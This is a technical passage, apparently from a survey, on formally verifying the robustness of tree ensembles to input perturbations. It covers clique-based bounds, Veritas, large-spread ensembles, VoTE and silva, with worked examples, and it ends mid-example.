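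### Combinations of leaves as cliques

Chen and colleagues worked with the leaf boxes directly. Applying their distance rule to a single tree with a separate box for every node would take time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Their faster version keeps one box during a traversal of the tree, changing one interval at each split and restoring it on the way back. Intervals only shrink on the way down, so the distance to the box never falls, and updating it takes one comparison per node. The total time is proportional to the number of nodes alone.

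The method represents an ensemble of K trees as a graph whose vertices are the leaves whose boxes overlap the region being checked. An edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from different trees and the graph is K-partite. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge, so a clique of K vertices contains one leaf from each tree.

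An input can reach all K leaves only if their boxes share a point. Edges guarantee merely that every two of them do. For boxes, fortunately, the second condition implies the first. Start with intervals I₁, …, I_n on a line, every two of which overlap. For each pair, pick a shared point y_ij = y_ji. Let a_i be the smallest and b_i the largest of the points picked in I_i. An interval contains everything between any two of its points, so it contains [a_i, b_i]. For any two different intervals,

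a_i ≤ y_ij ≤ b_j.

Let A be the largest of the a_i. Then a_i ≤ A ≤ b_i for every i, so A lies in every interval. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap for every feature, so applying the argument to each feature gives a point in all the boxes. Chen and colleagues prove this for half-open intervals. The version here works for both open and closed ends, so it also applies when one of the boxes is the closed region around the input. The cliques of K vertices are therefore exactly the combinations of leaves that some input in the region reaches.

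This works only if the region is a box. If the region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the leaf boxes x₁ > 0.9 and x₂ > 0.9 each overlap the disc and overlap each other, but any point in both boxes is at least 1.27 from the origin, so it lies outside the disc.

With at most n leaves per tree and d features, the number of such cliques is at most of order n^K and at most of order (2Kn)^d. The second bound is polynomial when the number of features is small and fixed, which is consistent with the hardness proof because the number of features there grows with the formula. Neither bound is useful in practice for data with hundreds of features.

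### Merging trees level by level

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a bound instead of an exact answer, and more computation can tighten it. If the original sum is negative, they need an upper bound on the sum over the region. The crudest one is the upper end of the summed interval from the previous section.

To improve the bound, the algorithm divides the trees into small groups of, say, two or four. It lists all the cliques within each group and replaces each clique with a single vertex, whose box is the overlap of the leaf boxes and whose value is the sum of the leaf outputs. Each group now behaves like one tree, and adding the highest value from each group gives a bound that no longer includes impossible combinations within a group. The algorithm can then merge the groups in the same way. Merging everything makes the bound exact, but the number of vertices can grow exponentially,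 so in practice the algorithm stops after a few levels.

In the two-tree example, one merge leaves three vertices with values 1, 4 and 1, which gives the correct minimum sum of 1.

The experiments compare this algorithm with the MILP method on gradient-boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The exact radius is the smallest change that alters the label, averaged over test inputs. The certified radius is the largest ε the merging algorithm proved safe in a ten-step binary search.

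| Data set | Trees | Exact radius | MILP time | Certified radius | Merging time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s | 12× |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s | 3.4× |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.030 | 4.64 s | 0.026 | 0.101 s | 46× |
| webspam | 100 | 0.00076 | 47.2 s | 0.0005 | 0.404 s | 117× |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.14 s | 71× |
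| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s | 3,163× |

(For ijcnn1 the paper prints a speed-up of 4.6, which does not fit its own times. The MILP averages for MNIST and HIGGS cover 50 inputs instead of 500.)

These speed-ups are for computing a lower bound instead of an exact answer. On MNIST the bound is nearly exact, but on webspam it certifies only about two-thirds of the true radius. Letting MILP's whole-number variables take fractional values also gives a lower bound, but does much worse. On HIGGS this took 50 minutes and certified only 0.00035, an eighth of the true radius.

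### Veritas

In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), Devos, Meert and Davis identified three weaknesses in the merging algorithm. It takes only a few steps, each requiring far more computation than the last, so it tends to stall. Much of the merging does not improve the bound, and the algorithm produces no concrete counterexample unless it runs to the end. Their tool Veritas, published in final form in 2021, searches the same graph in much smaller steps.

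A search state in Veritas is a list of leaves, one from each of the first few trees, whose boxes all overlap. Veritas extends a state by adding a leaf from the next tree that overlaps the region these boxes share. It ranks states by the sum of the chosen leaves' outputs plus an estimate for the remaining trees. The estimate is the sum of each remaining tree's highest output among leaves that overlap the shared region. It can be too high, because those leaves may not overlap each other, but it is never too low.

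Veritas uses A*, a standard form of best-first search, which always extends the state with the highest rank. When that state has a leaf from every tree, no other state can lead to a higher sum, so the search has found the maximum. Until then, the highest rank is an upper bound on the maximum, and it never rises as the search proceeds. If it drops below 0, the proof is complete and the search can stop.

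The two-tree example needs only one step. The search minimizes the sum, using the lowest reachable leaves as its estimate. The empty state has rank −1 − 1 = −2, the same inconclusive result as interval addition. Choosing x ≤ 3 in tree 1 gives 2 − 1 = 1. Choosing x > 3 leaves only the +2 leaf of tree 2 reachable, which gives −1 + 2 = 1. Both ranks are positive, so the label cannot change.

To get lower bounds, Veritas also runs a version of the search that gives the estimate less weight. This version favours states that already contain many leaves, so it reaches complete states quickly. Any point in the box of a complete state is a real input with a known output. A user who stops the search early therefore has an upper bound, a lower bound and an example.

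Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging algorithm on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, allowing each method 10 seconds per bound. Veritas gave the better bound in all 12,600 calculations, and in 59% of them it reached the other method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. The better bounds changed the certified radius in only 15.5% of the searches. In 99% of the searches, Veritas could also show that its radius was the best possible, because it had a proof on one side of a single whole-number distance and a counterexample on the other. On other data sets, they set random limits on the features and searched for the highest output, and Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often. They did not run VoTE or silva.

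Veritas accepts other constraints, as long as it can detect when a partial list of leaves already violates them. In one test, a model predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, and Veritas searched for a limited number of extra words that would raise the prediction most. Given "epic" and "challenge", it found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude.

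### More than two classes

All these methods decide whether one sum can change sign. To handle several classes, Chen and colleagues compare the original class c with one other class at a time, subtracting c's score from the other's. If the difference stays negative throughout the region for every other class, the classifier always predicts c there and is therefore stable.

A positive difference is easier to misread, because a class can outscore c without becoming the label. Suppose an altered input gives c a score of 0.3, a second class 0.4 and a third class 0.5. The second class outscores c, but the label is the third class. If a verifier reports from this that the attacker can obtain the second class, it may be wrong, and so may its estimate of the smallest change that produces that class. Devos, Cascioli and Davis reported in 2024 that naive one-versus-other reductions can give wrong verdicts,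 and they proposed a successor to Veritas for multi-class ensembles. Which label the input receives matters when some mistakes are worse than others, for instance when a detector separates harmless files from several families of malware and only the label "harmless" helps the attacker.

### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, avoid the hard cases by restricting the model. Let k be the largest change that the attacker can make. An ensemble is large-spread if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds v and v' satisfy

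|v − v'| > 2k.

An attacker can move feature i only within [x_i − k, x_i + k], an interval of width 2k. Under the large-spread condition, at most one tree has thresholds for that feature in the interval, so changing the feature can affect the path through only one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and do not conflict.

Without this condition, two trees can both be vulnerable, but never to the same altered input. In an example from the paper, one tree has a threshold at 10 and another at 12, the input has the value 11, and k is 2. Fooling the first tree requires lowering the value to 10 or less, while fooling the second requires raising it above 12.

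Verification is simple when the trees of a large-spread ensemble vote. For each tree, the algorithm finds the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. It sorts these changes by size, takes the smallest ones until their trees form a majority, and checks whether the combined change is within k. This works for the L∞ distance, for the number of changed features (L0), and for the other standard Lp distances, such as L1 and L2, in which the sizes of separate changes add up after being raised to the power p. The running time is of order N + m log m for N nodes and m trees. If the attacker may change a limited number of features by any amount, the definition of large spread in effect forbids two trees from sharing a feature.

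*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosting, where the choice of distance matters. L∞ limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at once. Adding up the values of those leaves gives the worst case in time proportional to N. This is again the sum of intervals, and it is exact here because any combination of reachable leaves can occur.

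Under the other distances, all the changes share a single budget. With votes, every tree counts the same, so the attacker picks the trees that need the smallest changes. Boosted trees differ both in how much change they need and in how far they move the sum, and choosing the best set within a budget is the knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard here by translating the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive whole numbers s₁, …, s_m add up to exactly G. Tree i has a single test, x_i ≤ s_i, and returns 0 if it holds and s_i if it fails. Every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), and the attacker has an L1 budget of G and needs a sum of at least G. Crossing the thresholds of a chosen subset takes a total change that is smaller than the subset's total, but by less than 1. A successful attack therefore uses a subset whose total is at least G and less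 than G + 1, which means it is exactly G.

A standard table-filling algorithm for the knapsack problem still works well when the budget is a small whole number, such as three changed features. For L1 and L2, the knapsack weights must first be scaled to whole numbers. Rounding the weights down and the budget up may cause false alarms, but it won't cause the algorithm to miss an attack.

Ordinary training almost never produces large-spread ensembles, because different trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most informative features. The 2023 method trains an ordinary forest, selects trees whose thresholds conflict little, and pushes apart the thresholds that do conflict. The 2024 method changes the boosting algorithm so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees.

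The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data and the method. In the 2023 experiments, forests of 101 trees kept their accuracy of 99% on two MNIST digits. For malware detection on the REWEMA data set, accuracy fell from 98% to 89% at the smallest k, while robustness rose only from 88% to 89%. For spam detection, accuracy fell from 94% to 85% at the largest k. Boosting, tested in a second study, lost much less accuracy. Under L∞, accuracy was unchanged to the nearest percentage point on all three data sets, and under L0 and L1 the largest loss was three points. REWEMA was not one of those data sets, so it is unclear whether boosting would have avoided the worst loss in the first study.

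In return, verification becomes predictable. In the 2023 study, checking all the MNIST test images took 129 seconds, whereas silva, on an ordinary forest of the same size, left 190 images undecided. But fast verification is guaranteed only up to the k chosen before training. A larger k requires a new model, and the method does not help with an ensemble that is already in use.

### Boxes and bounds outside abstract interpretation

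MILP and SMT methods translate the ensemble into formulas and pass them to a solver. The merging algorithm, Veritas and the large-spread verifiers instead work with leaf boxes and bounds on sums, and their simplest bound is the one abstract interpretation gives. Chen and colleagues describe an early bound by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani as a special case of theirs.

These methods differ from abstract interpretation in how they justify their results. The clique method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common point. This fails for most other shapes. Three long strips can cross in pairs, like the sides of a triangle, without a point common to all three. Trees whose tests combine several features can have leaf regions like these, and a clique would then no longer prove that any input reaches all its leaves. Abstract interpretation needs only sound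 operations, and a designer can prove soundness separately for boxes, polyhedra or any other domain. A verifier built this way is complete only if its refinement eventually settles every case. VoTE is close to the border between the two approaches, since it also refines its boxes one tree at a time.

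## VoTE: interval bounds refined tree by tree, 2018–2019

VoTE began as a program that listed every combination of leaves an input could reach. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani described the first version, VoRF (Verifier of Random Forests), in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018). They argued that the method was simple enough that a verifier based on it could be certified for use in safety-critical systems. In 2019 they added support for gradient boosting and renamed the tool VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles). Later that year they built interval bounds into the search, so that one calculation could settle many combinations at once.

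### Listing the feasible combinations

VoRF starts with a box that covers the inputs to check and a total of zero for each class. It walks down the first tree, and each split cuts the box at its threshold. At a leaf, VoRF adds the stored output to the totals and moves on to the next tree with the reduced box. After the last tree, it divides the totals by the number of trees.

The result is a box of inputs and the single output they all produce. A separate component checks whether this output satisfies the required property. If it does, the search goes back to the most recent split with an unexplored side. Otherwise, the search stops and reports the box as a counterexample.

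With B trees of depth d there are up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, but the search never visits the infeasible ones. When the current box lies entirely on one side of a threshold, VoRF skips the other side and every combination that would follow from it. Suppose an ensemble has 25 trees of depth 10, and one leaf of the second tree cannot occur with the chosen leaf of the first. Skipping that leaf removes all 2^230 combinations of leaves from the other 23 trees.

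How much this helps depends on how often the trees test the same features. If all 25 trees test only one feature, the same in every tree, they have at most 25 × 1,023 = 25,575 thresholds. These cut the number line into at most 25,576 pieces, so at most that many of the 2^250 leaf combinations are feasible. If no two trees share a feature, leaves from different trees never conflict and every combination is feasible. This explains why Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the method practical for data with few features, with up to 25 trees of depth up to 20, but had difficulty with images.

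When a split cuts a box in two, VoTE explores the smaller piece first. A smaller box tends to overlap fewer leaves in the remaining trees, so the search usually finishes it sooner. If the smaller piece contains a counterexample, the search can stop without exploring the larger one. When the property holds, the search has to explore both pieces, so this order doesn't reduce the number of boxes it explores.

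### A bound from one pass over the leaves

VoRF could also bound a forest's output with much less computation, by taking the highest and lowest values stored in any leaf for each class. These bounds hold because a forest averages its trees' outputs, and an average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged. The same reasoning fails for boosting, which adds the outputs, because a sum can exceed its largest term.

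The 2019 version takes the minimum and maximum separately for each tree and adds them up:

Σ_b min_i y_{b,i} ≤ Σ_b t_b(x) ≤ Σ_b max_i y_{b,i},

where y_{b,i} is the output at leaf i of tree b. For a forest, both ends are then divided by B. The new bound is never wider than the old one and is often narrower. If one tree stores 0.1 and 0.3 for a class and another stores 0.6 and 0.9, the old bound on the average is [0.1, 0.9], while the new one is [0.35, 0.6].

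Computing either bound requires visiting each leaf once, or B·2^d visits in all. The total is proportional to the number of trees but doubles with each extra level of depth.

One pass can be enough to prove a property of all inputs. For example, the class probabilities a forest returns should always lie between 0 and 1. If every leaf stores numbers in that range, the bound proves the property. When the bound was inconclusive, VoRF went back to listing combinations.

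This bound is of little use for a small region around one input, because the extreme leaves may be far from that region. The ensemble transformer f̂ described earlier counts only the leaves that overlap a given box, so its bound is valid for that box and usually much tighter.

### Adding bounds to the search

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) combined the two techniques by bounding the output at each stage of the search. If the bound settles the property for the current box, VoTE does not split that box again. With k trees still unexplored, this can skip up to 2^(d·k) combinations, including feasible ones that the earlier version had to list. In their tests on small ensembles with few features, the new version was often tens or hundreds of times faster.

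The component that examines each bound is the property checker. It receives a box of inputs and a box of possible outputs, and returns one of three results:

- Pass, if every possible output is acceptable for every input in the box;
- Fail, if none of the possible outputs is acceptable;
- Unsure, otherwise.

For robustness, the checker returns Pass if the correct label l is the only label that the possible outputs can produce, and Fail if none of them can produce l. With one score interval per class, it returns Pass when the lower bound for l exceeds the upper bound for every other class, and Fail when the upper bound for l is below the lower bound for some other class. The checker must break ties the same way the classifier does.

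A Fail means that every input in the box is a counterexample, because the possible outputs include all the real ones and none of them is acceptable. A box with both good and bad inputs gives Unsure.

Because the search uses only these three results, a user can verify a different property by replacing the checker. Törnblom's public code repository for the tool, *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)*, includes Python bindings for this purpose. Törnblom and colleagues later used the same search to check rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

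### The algorithm, step by step

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stated the method as a recursive algorithm. Its inputs are a box x̂, a property checker, and the set F of trees that the search has not yet used for splitting. F initially contains every tree.

1. Compute the possible outputs, ŷ = f̂(x̂).
2. Give x̂ and ŷ to the property checker. On Pass, return True. On Fail, return False.
3. On Unsure, remove one tree T from F. Take the overlap of x̂ with each leaf box of T, and run the algorithm on each overlap with the remaining trees.
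4. Return True if all these runs return True, and False otherwise.

Step 3 must skip leaf boxes that do not overlap x̂, because their intersection with x̂ is empty. An empty box contains no inputs and therefore no counterexample, but the robustness checker as defined in 2019 would return Fail for it because its set of possible labels is empty and so does not include the correct label.

The 2019 implementation uses a slightly different order, splitting the starting box by the first tree before it computes any bound. It therefore makes that split even when a bound on the whole box would have been enough.

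### The two-tree example, refined

In the earlier example, tree 1 returns +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise, and tree 2 returns −1 if x ≤ 2.5 and +2 otherwise. The label is "positive" if the sum exceeds 0, and the region to check is [2, 4]. The checker returns Pass if the lower bound on the sum is above 0, Fail if the upper bound is at most 0, and Unsure otherwise.

| Box | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Result |
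|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−2, 4] | Unsure |
| [2, 3] | 2 | [−1, 2] | [1, 4] | Pass |
| (3, 4] | −1 | 2 | [1, 1] | Pass |

Splitting at tree 1's threshold removes the false alarm. The two smaller boxes together cover [2, 4], so every input in the region has the label "positive".

The box [2, 3] still overlaps both leaves of tree 2, but the algorithm does not need to separate them because even the lower-valued leaf gives a positive sum. The earlier version of VoTE would have listed three combinations here. With only two trees, this saves one box, but in a larger ensemble a Pass at this stage would also let the algorithm skip splitting by all the later trees.

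Now suppose tree 2's threshold is 3.5 instead of 2.5.

| Box | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−2, 4] | Unsure |
| [2, 3] | 2 | −1 | [1, 1] | Pass |
| (3, 4] | −1 | [−1, 2] | [−2, 1] | Unsure |
| (3, 3.5] | −1 | −1 | [−2, −2] | Fail |

The first row is the same as before, so the bound on [2, 4] cannot distinguish a stable ensemble from an unstable one. This time the search has to split by both trees, and it finds a real counterexample. At x = 3.2, for instance, both trees return −1 and the label is "negative". The search can then stop without checking (3.5, 4].

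The order of the trees can change the amount of work. Suppose the original, stable example also has a tree 3, which tests a second feature and returns 0 or 0.5, and the region includes inputs on both sides of its threshold. If the algorithm splits by tree 1 first, the sums on the two pieces lie in [1, 4.5] and [1, 1.5], so two boxes are again enough. If it splits by tree 3 first, the sums lie in [−2, 4] and [−1.5, 4.5]. Both intervals are inconclusive, so the algorithm has to split each piece by tree 1, which makes four boxes. VoTE uses the trees in the order they appear in the model file. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that a user can rearrange the file to try another order, and they leave the search for a good order to later work.

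### Termination and completeness

The algorithm always stops. Each recursive run has one tree fewer in F, so the recursion goes at most B levels below the first run. A run starts at most 2^d others, one per leaf of the tree it removes. The total number of runs is therefore at most

1 + 2^d + 2^(2d) + … + 2^(B·d),

which is finite, though it can be enormous. The hardness result leads one to expect exponential growth in the worst case.

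A result of True is always correct. If it comes from a Pass, every possible output is acceptable, and because f̂ is sound, the possible outputs include all the real ones. If it comes from step 4, all the smaller runs returned True. Their boxes cover x̂ because the leaf boxes of a tree cover the whole input space. The larger run is therefore correct if the smaller ones are, and the claim follows by induction from the last runs back to the first.

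A result of False is also correct. It arises only if some run ended in a Fail, and a Fail on a box that contains at least one legitimate input means a real counterexample exists.

The algorithm never returns Unsure with no tree left to split by. When F is empty, the search has cut the box by every tree, so the box lies inside one leaf box per tree. The transformer then collects one output from each tree, and these outputs sum to a single value per class. Those values determine the label, so a robustness check must return Pass or Fail, which makes VoTE complete for robustness.

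The completeness proof relies on two conditions beyond soundness. One is that the transformer f̂ must be exact on a box that reaches one leaf per tree. In their 2021 description, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani formally require only that f̂ be sound, but they assume this exactness when they describe the last step. Soundness alone is not enough, because a transformer that always returned "any output is possible" would be sound but would never settle anything.

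The other condition is that the property checker must decide every case in which the output is a single value. The general checker from 2019 does so when the same outputs are acceptable throughout the starting box, as in robustness. For other properties it may not, and the user must supply a checker that does. For example, suppose the output must be at least as large as the input x, and the output is 1 everywhere on the box [0, 2]. Inputs up to 1 satisfy the requirement and the others violate it, so the general checker returns Unsure, and no tree remains to split the box.

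### Why memory grows linearly

The number of runs can be exponential, but the algorithm does not have to store them all. It finishes one piece of a box before starting the next, and it needs to keep only the result of each finished piece. The unfinished runs therefore always form a single chain from the first run to the current one. Each run has one tree fewer than the run that started it, so the chain contains at most B + 1 runs.

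Each unfinished run stores a box, the bounds on its outputs, and its position among the leaves of the tree it is splitting by. For a fixed number of features and classes and a fixed tree depth, memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of trees, as does the size of the model itself. With 32 bits for each end of an interval, a box for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes about 6 kilobytes, so the 51 boxes in the longest chain for 50 trees take about 320 kilobytes. A search that split every inconclusive box by one tree before moving on to the next might have to store exponentially many boxes at once.

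### Why the bounds do not survive softmax

A boosted classifier with three or more classes normally applies the softmax function to its scores. (The formula in the 2019 refinement paper divides by the sum of the scores, but it should divide by the sum of their exponentials.) Softmax is monotone in a technical sense, which might suggest that applying it to the lower ends of the score intervals gives lower bounds on the probabilities, and applying it to the upper ends gives upper bounds.

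This is incorrect for softmax, because raising some scores and lowering none can still reduce a probability. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so one probability cannot rise unless another falls.

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "monotone" for a different property. They prove that, for any two lists of scores z and z',

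Σ_i (softmax(z)_i − softmax(z')_i) · (z_i − z'_i) ≥ 0.

This inequality limits the sum over all classes, but an individual probability can still fall when no score does. Changing the scores from (0, 0) to (1, 0), for example, changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.73, 0.27). The sum is 0.23 × 1 − 0.23 × 0 = 0.23, which satisfies Gao and Pavel's result.

Suppose a box of inputs reaches two leaves of a single tree, with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each class's score then lies in [0, 1]. Softmax gives (0.5, 0.5) for both the lower ends (0, 0) and the upper ends (1, 1). Using these results as bounds would fix each class's probability at 0.5, but the real probabilities are (0.73, 0.27) at one leaf and (0.27, 0.73) at the other. A checker that used these bounds would wrongly accept the claim that no class ever has a probability above 0.6, and wrongly reject the claim that the more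 likely class always has a probability of at least 0.7.

Such bounds can also produce a false proof of robustness. Suppose the two leaves have scores (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the first class is the correct label. The score intervals are then [0, 3] for the first class and [0, 1] for the second.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the lower ends (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax of the upper ends (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
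| Real probabilities at leaf (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Real probabilities at leaf (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first class's supposed lower bound, 0.50, is above the second class's supposed upper bound, 0.12, so the checker would return Pass, even though inputs that reach the leaf with scores (0, 1) get the second label. With two scores, this test amounts to comparing the midpoints of the intervals, here 1.5 and 0.5, and a higher midpoint does not prove that any particular input gets the first label. Adding a third class with a very low score would not prevent the error.

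A verdict can be wrong only for multi-class boosting, when the checker applies softmax to the ends of intervals wider than a single point and accepts a Pass or Fail from the result. Random forests and two-class boosting with a single sum are safe, because division by the number of trees and the sigmoid are both increasing functions of one number. A box that reaches only one leaf per tree is also safe, because its lower and upper output bounds are equal and softmax gives the exact probabilities.

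If a property concerns only the label, comparing the raw scores avoids the problem, because softmax preserves their order. In the last example, the raw intervals [0, 3] and [0, 1] overlap, so the checker returns Unsure. VoTE then splits the box, reaches the leaf with scores (0, 1), and correctly returns False.

Verifying properties of the probabilities themselves requires valid bounds on softmax. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), a study of language classifiers, computes the upper bound for a class from that class's maximum score and the minimum scores of all other classes. The lower bound uses the class's minimum score and the others' maximum scores. When both scores lie in [0, 1], this gives [0.27, 0.73] for each class, which matches the real extremes in the first example.

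These bounds can still be loose when scores rise and fall together. If the two leaves have scores (0, 0) and (3, 3), both probabilities are always 0.5, but separate score intervals allow anything from 0.05 to 0.95. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives a formula that uses the differences between scores instead. If the score of class j minus the score of class 1 is at most u_j, then the probability of class 1 is at least

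1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠1} e^(u_j)).

Lower bounds on the same differences give an upper bound on the probability. For a tree ensemble, a verifier can subtract the scores inside each leaf before taking the hull. In the example with leaves (0, 0) and (3, 3), the difference is 0 at both leaves, so the formula gives exactly 0.5.

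## silva: a framework for any abstract domain, 2020

VoTE represents every region as a box. In April 2020, in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, Ranzato and Zanella described a verifier that can use any abstract domain with a few basic operations. Some of their conditions on the domain make proofs of stability correct, and a stricter one makes the verifier complete. They also wrote a tool, silva (Latin for "forest"), in about 5,000 lines of C.

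### From score bounds to labels

Suppose an analysis has bounded the scores on a description a, so that for every input in γ(a) the score of class i lies between low_i and high_i. The abstract classifier Ĉ returns the labels that could still win:

Ĉ(a) = {i : high_i ≥ low_j for every j ≠ i}.

Silva drops a label only if another label's lowest possible score is higher than the dropped label's highest possible score. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with four labels.

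| Label | Score interval | Highest lower bound among the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [4, 6] | 5 (label 3) | kept |
| 2 | [0, 2] | 5 (label 3) | dropped |
| 3 | [5, 7] | 4 (label 1) | kept |
| 4 | [1, 4] | 5 (label 3) | dropped |

Labels 1 and 4 could tie at a score of 4, so label 1 does not eliminate label 4. Label 3 does eliminate label 4, because label 3's score is never below 5.

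This rule never drops a label that some input gets. Suppose an input x in γ(a) gets label i. Then no label has a higher score at x, so for every other label j

high_i ≥ score_i(x) ≥ score_j(x) ≥ low_j,

and Ĉ(a) keeps i.

If a covers the region N around x, checking that Ĉ(a) = C(x) is then enough to prove that the classifier is stable on N. Every label that occurs in N belongs to Ĉ(a) and therefore to C(x), and every label in C(x) occurs in N because x is in N. A stable classifier can still fail this check, since Ĉ(a) may contain labels that no input in N gets.

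When x has a single label, this test is equivalent to VoTE's Pass. The label with the highest lower bound always survives, so if only one label survives, it must be that one. Its lower bound then exceeds the upper bound of every dropped label, which is VoTE's condition.

When x has tied labels, passing the test doesn't prove that every input in the region has the same labels as x. Suppose x has the labels {2, 7} and a neighbour has only {7}. The union of the labels in the region is still {2, 7}, so the classifier is stable under the 2020 definition. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) requires every input in the region to have the same set of labels as x, which makes the neighbour a counterexample. But it keeps the old test, which would report stability here. The difference doesn't affect robustness, which requires x to have one correct label.

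### Reachable leaves in any domain

To bound the scores, the analysis must determine which leaves the inputs in a region can reach. In the framework, each leaf stores its scores, the conditions on the path to it, and a description of the inputs that meet those conditions. The analysis treats a leaf as reachable from an abstract value *a* if the meet of *a* and the leaf's description is not ⊥.

Ranzato and Zanella set three conditions so that this test misses no leaf. The element ⊥ must stand for the empty set. The leaf's description must cover every legitimate input that reaches the leaf. The meet must keep every point its two arguments share, though it may add others. The analysis can then bound each tree's scores over the reachable leaves and combine the trees with any sound form of addition.

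A leaf's description can be much coarser than its conditions. In the paper's example, a leaf has the conditions x₁ > 4.1 and x₃ ≤ 2.02, and its description puts x₁ in [0, +∞) and x₃ in (0, 3]. The description of x₃ excludes zero and negative numbers, so it is sound only if x₃ is positive for every legitimate input.

None of these conditions is specific to intervals, so a region can also be described by constraints that relate several features. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a leaf with the conditions −1 < x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ −1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 in this leaf, so no input with x₁ + x₂ = 4 can reach it. A box analysis cannot detect this, because the smallest box around the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 is the whole plane.

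### Splits that a domain can represent exactly

Completeness also requires the domain to have two functions for handling splits. Given a description a and a split, one returns a description of exactly the inputs in γ(a) that pass the test, and the other does the same for those that fail. As shown earlier, boxes with open or closed ends satisfy this requirement for tests of the form x_i ≤ k.

Boxes can't accurately represent a test such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The inputs that fail it fill half of the plane, and the only box that contains them all is the whole plane. If a leaf on that side is described by a box, the box excludes nothing, so even a tiny region around (0, 0) appears to reach the leaf, although every input in that region passes the test.

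Ranzato and Zanella propose octagons for tests of the form ±x_i ± x_j ≤ k. An octagon is a set of points defined by inequalities of this form and bounds on single features. Adding the test's inequality to an octagon gives another octagon, which contains exactly the inputs that pass. Inputs that fail satisfy a strict inequality, such as x₁ + x₂ > 1. Octagons are usually defined with only non-strict inequalities, so describing these inputs exactly over the real numbers requires open edges, just as boxes need open ends.

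For tests that add up more than two features, the paper proposes octahedra, whose inequalities can add and subtract any number of features. Octahedra can represent x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ k exactly, again if strict inequalities are allowed. But they can't give features different weights, so they can't represent 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ k exactly. The paper mentions trees that test weighted sums as a use for such domains, but these trees need polyhedra in general, which can require far more computation.

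The tool implements much less than the framework allows. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Silva*, lists two domains, "interval" and "hyperrectangle", but not octagons or polyhedra. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) also objects that silva supports only L∞ attackers, which do not represent realistic threats. The README also lists an option to read the perturbation from a file.

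### The algorithm as printed

Ranzato and Zanella's Algorithm 1 maintains a list of pieces that should together make up the region, and a set L of labels that may still occur in that region.

1. Compute C(x). Start with the whole region as the only piece and with every label in L.
2. If L = C(x), stop and report that the classifier is stable. Otherwise take the next tree.
3. For each piece b, compute Ĉ(b). If it shares no label with C(x), stop, report that the classifier is unstable, and return b.
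4. If Ĉ(b) = C(x), keep b as it is. Otherwise replace b with the descriptions of the leaves that b can reach in the current tree.
5. Replace L with all the labels found in this round, and return to step 2.
6. When no tree is left, report "stable" if L = C(x) and "unstable" otherwise.

A piece returned in step 3 is a set of counterexamples, since every input in it gets a label different from x's. The user can pick any legitimate input from it. Ranzato and Zanella produced their altered image of a 7 by choosing a point at random from such a box.

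Unlike VoTE, Algorithm 1 finishes a round over all the pieces before it uses another tree, so the list can grow exponentially.

The pseudocode does not fix the order in which step 3 examines the pieces. As in VoTE, a good order saves time only if the forest is unstable. silva uses best-first search, which always picks the piece that looks most likely to be a counterexample. To save space, the 2020 paper omits the formula for this estimate and refers readers to the source code.

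A user can also set a time limit for each input. If time runs out, silva returns the labels it has not yet ruled out. This set is sound, because it contains every label that occurs in the region, but it may be too large to settle the question.

### Errors in the pseudocode

Ranzato and Zanella annotate Algorithm 1 with invariants, conditions that should hold at given lines. One is that the pieces form a partition of the region, so they must not overlap or extend beyond it. Step 4 (line 11 in the paper) breaks this invariant because it adds the complete leaf descriptions to the list, when it should add only the parts inside b.

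A variant of the earlier two-tree example shows how this changes the verdict. Tree 1 returns +2 if x ≤ 3 and −1 otherwise. Tree 2 returns −5 if x ≤ 0, −1 if 0 < x ≤ 2.5, and +2 if x > 2.5. The label is "positive" when the sum exceeds 0, and the region is [2, 4]. The sum is always 1 or 4 there, so the classifier is stable.

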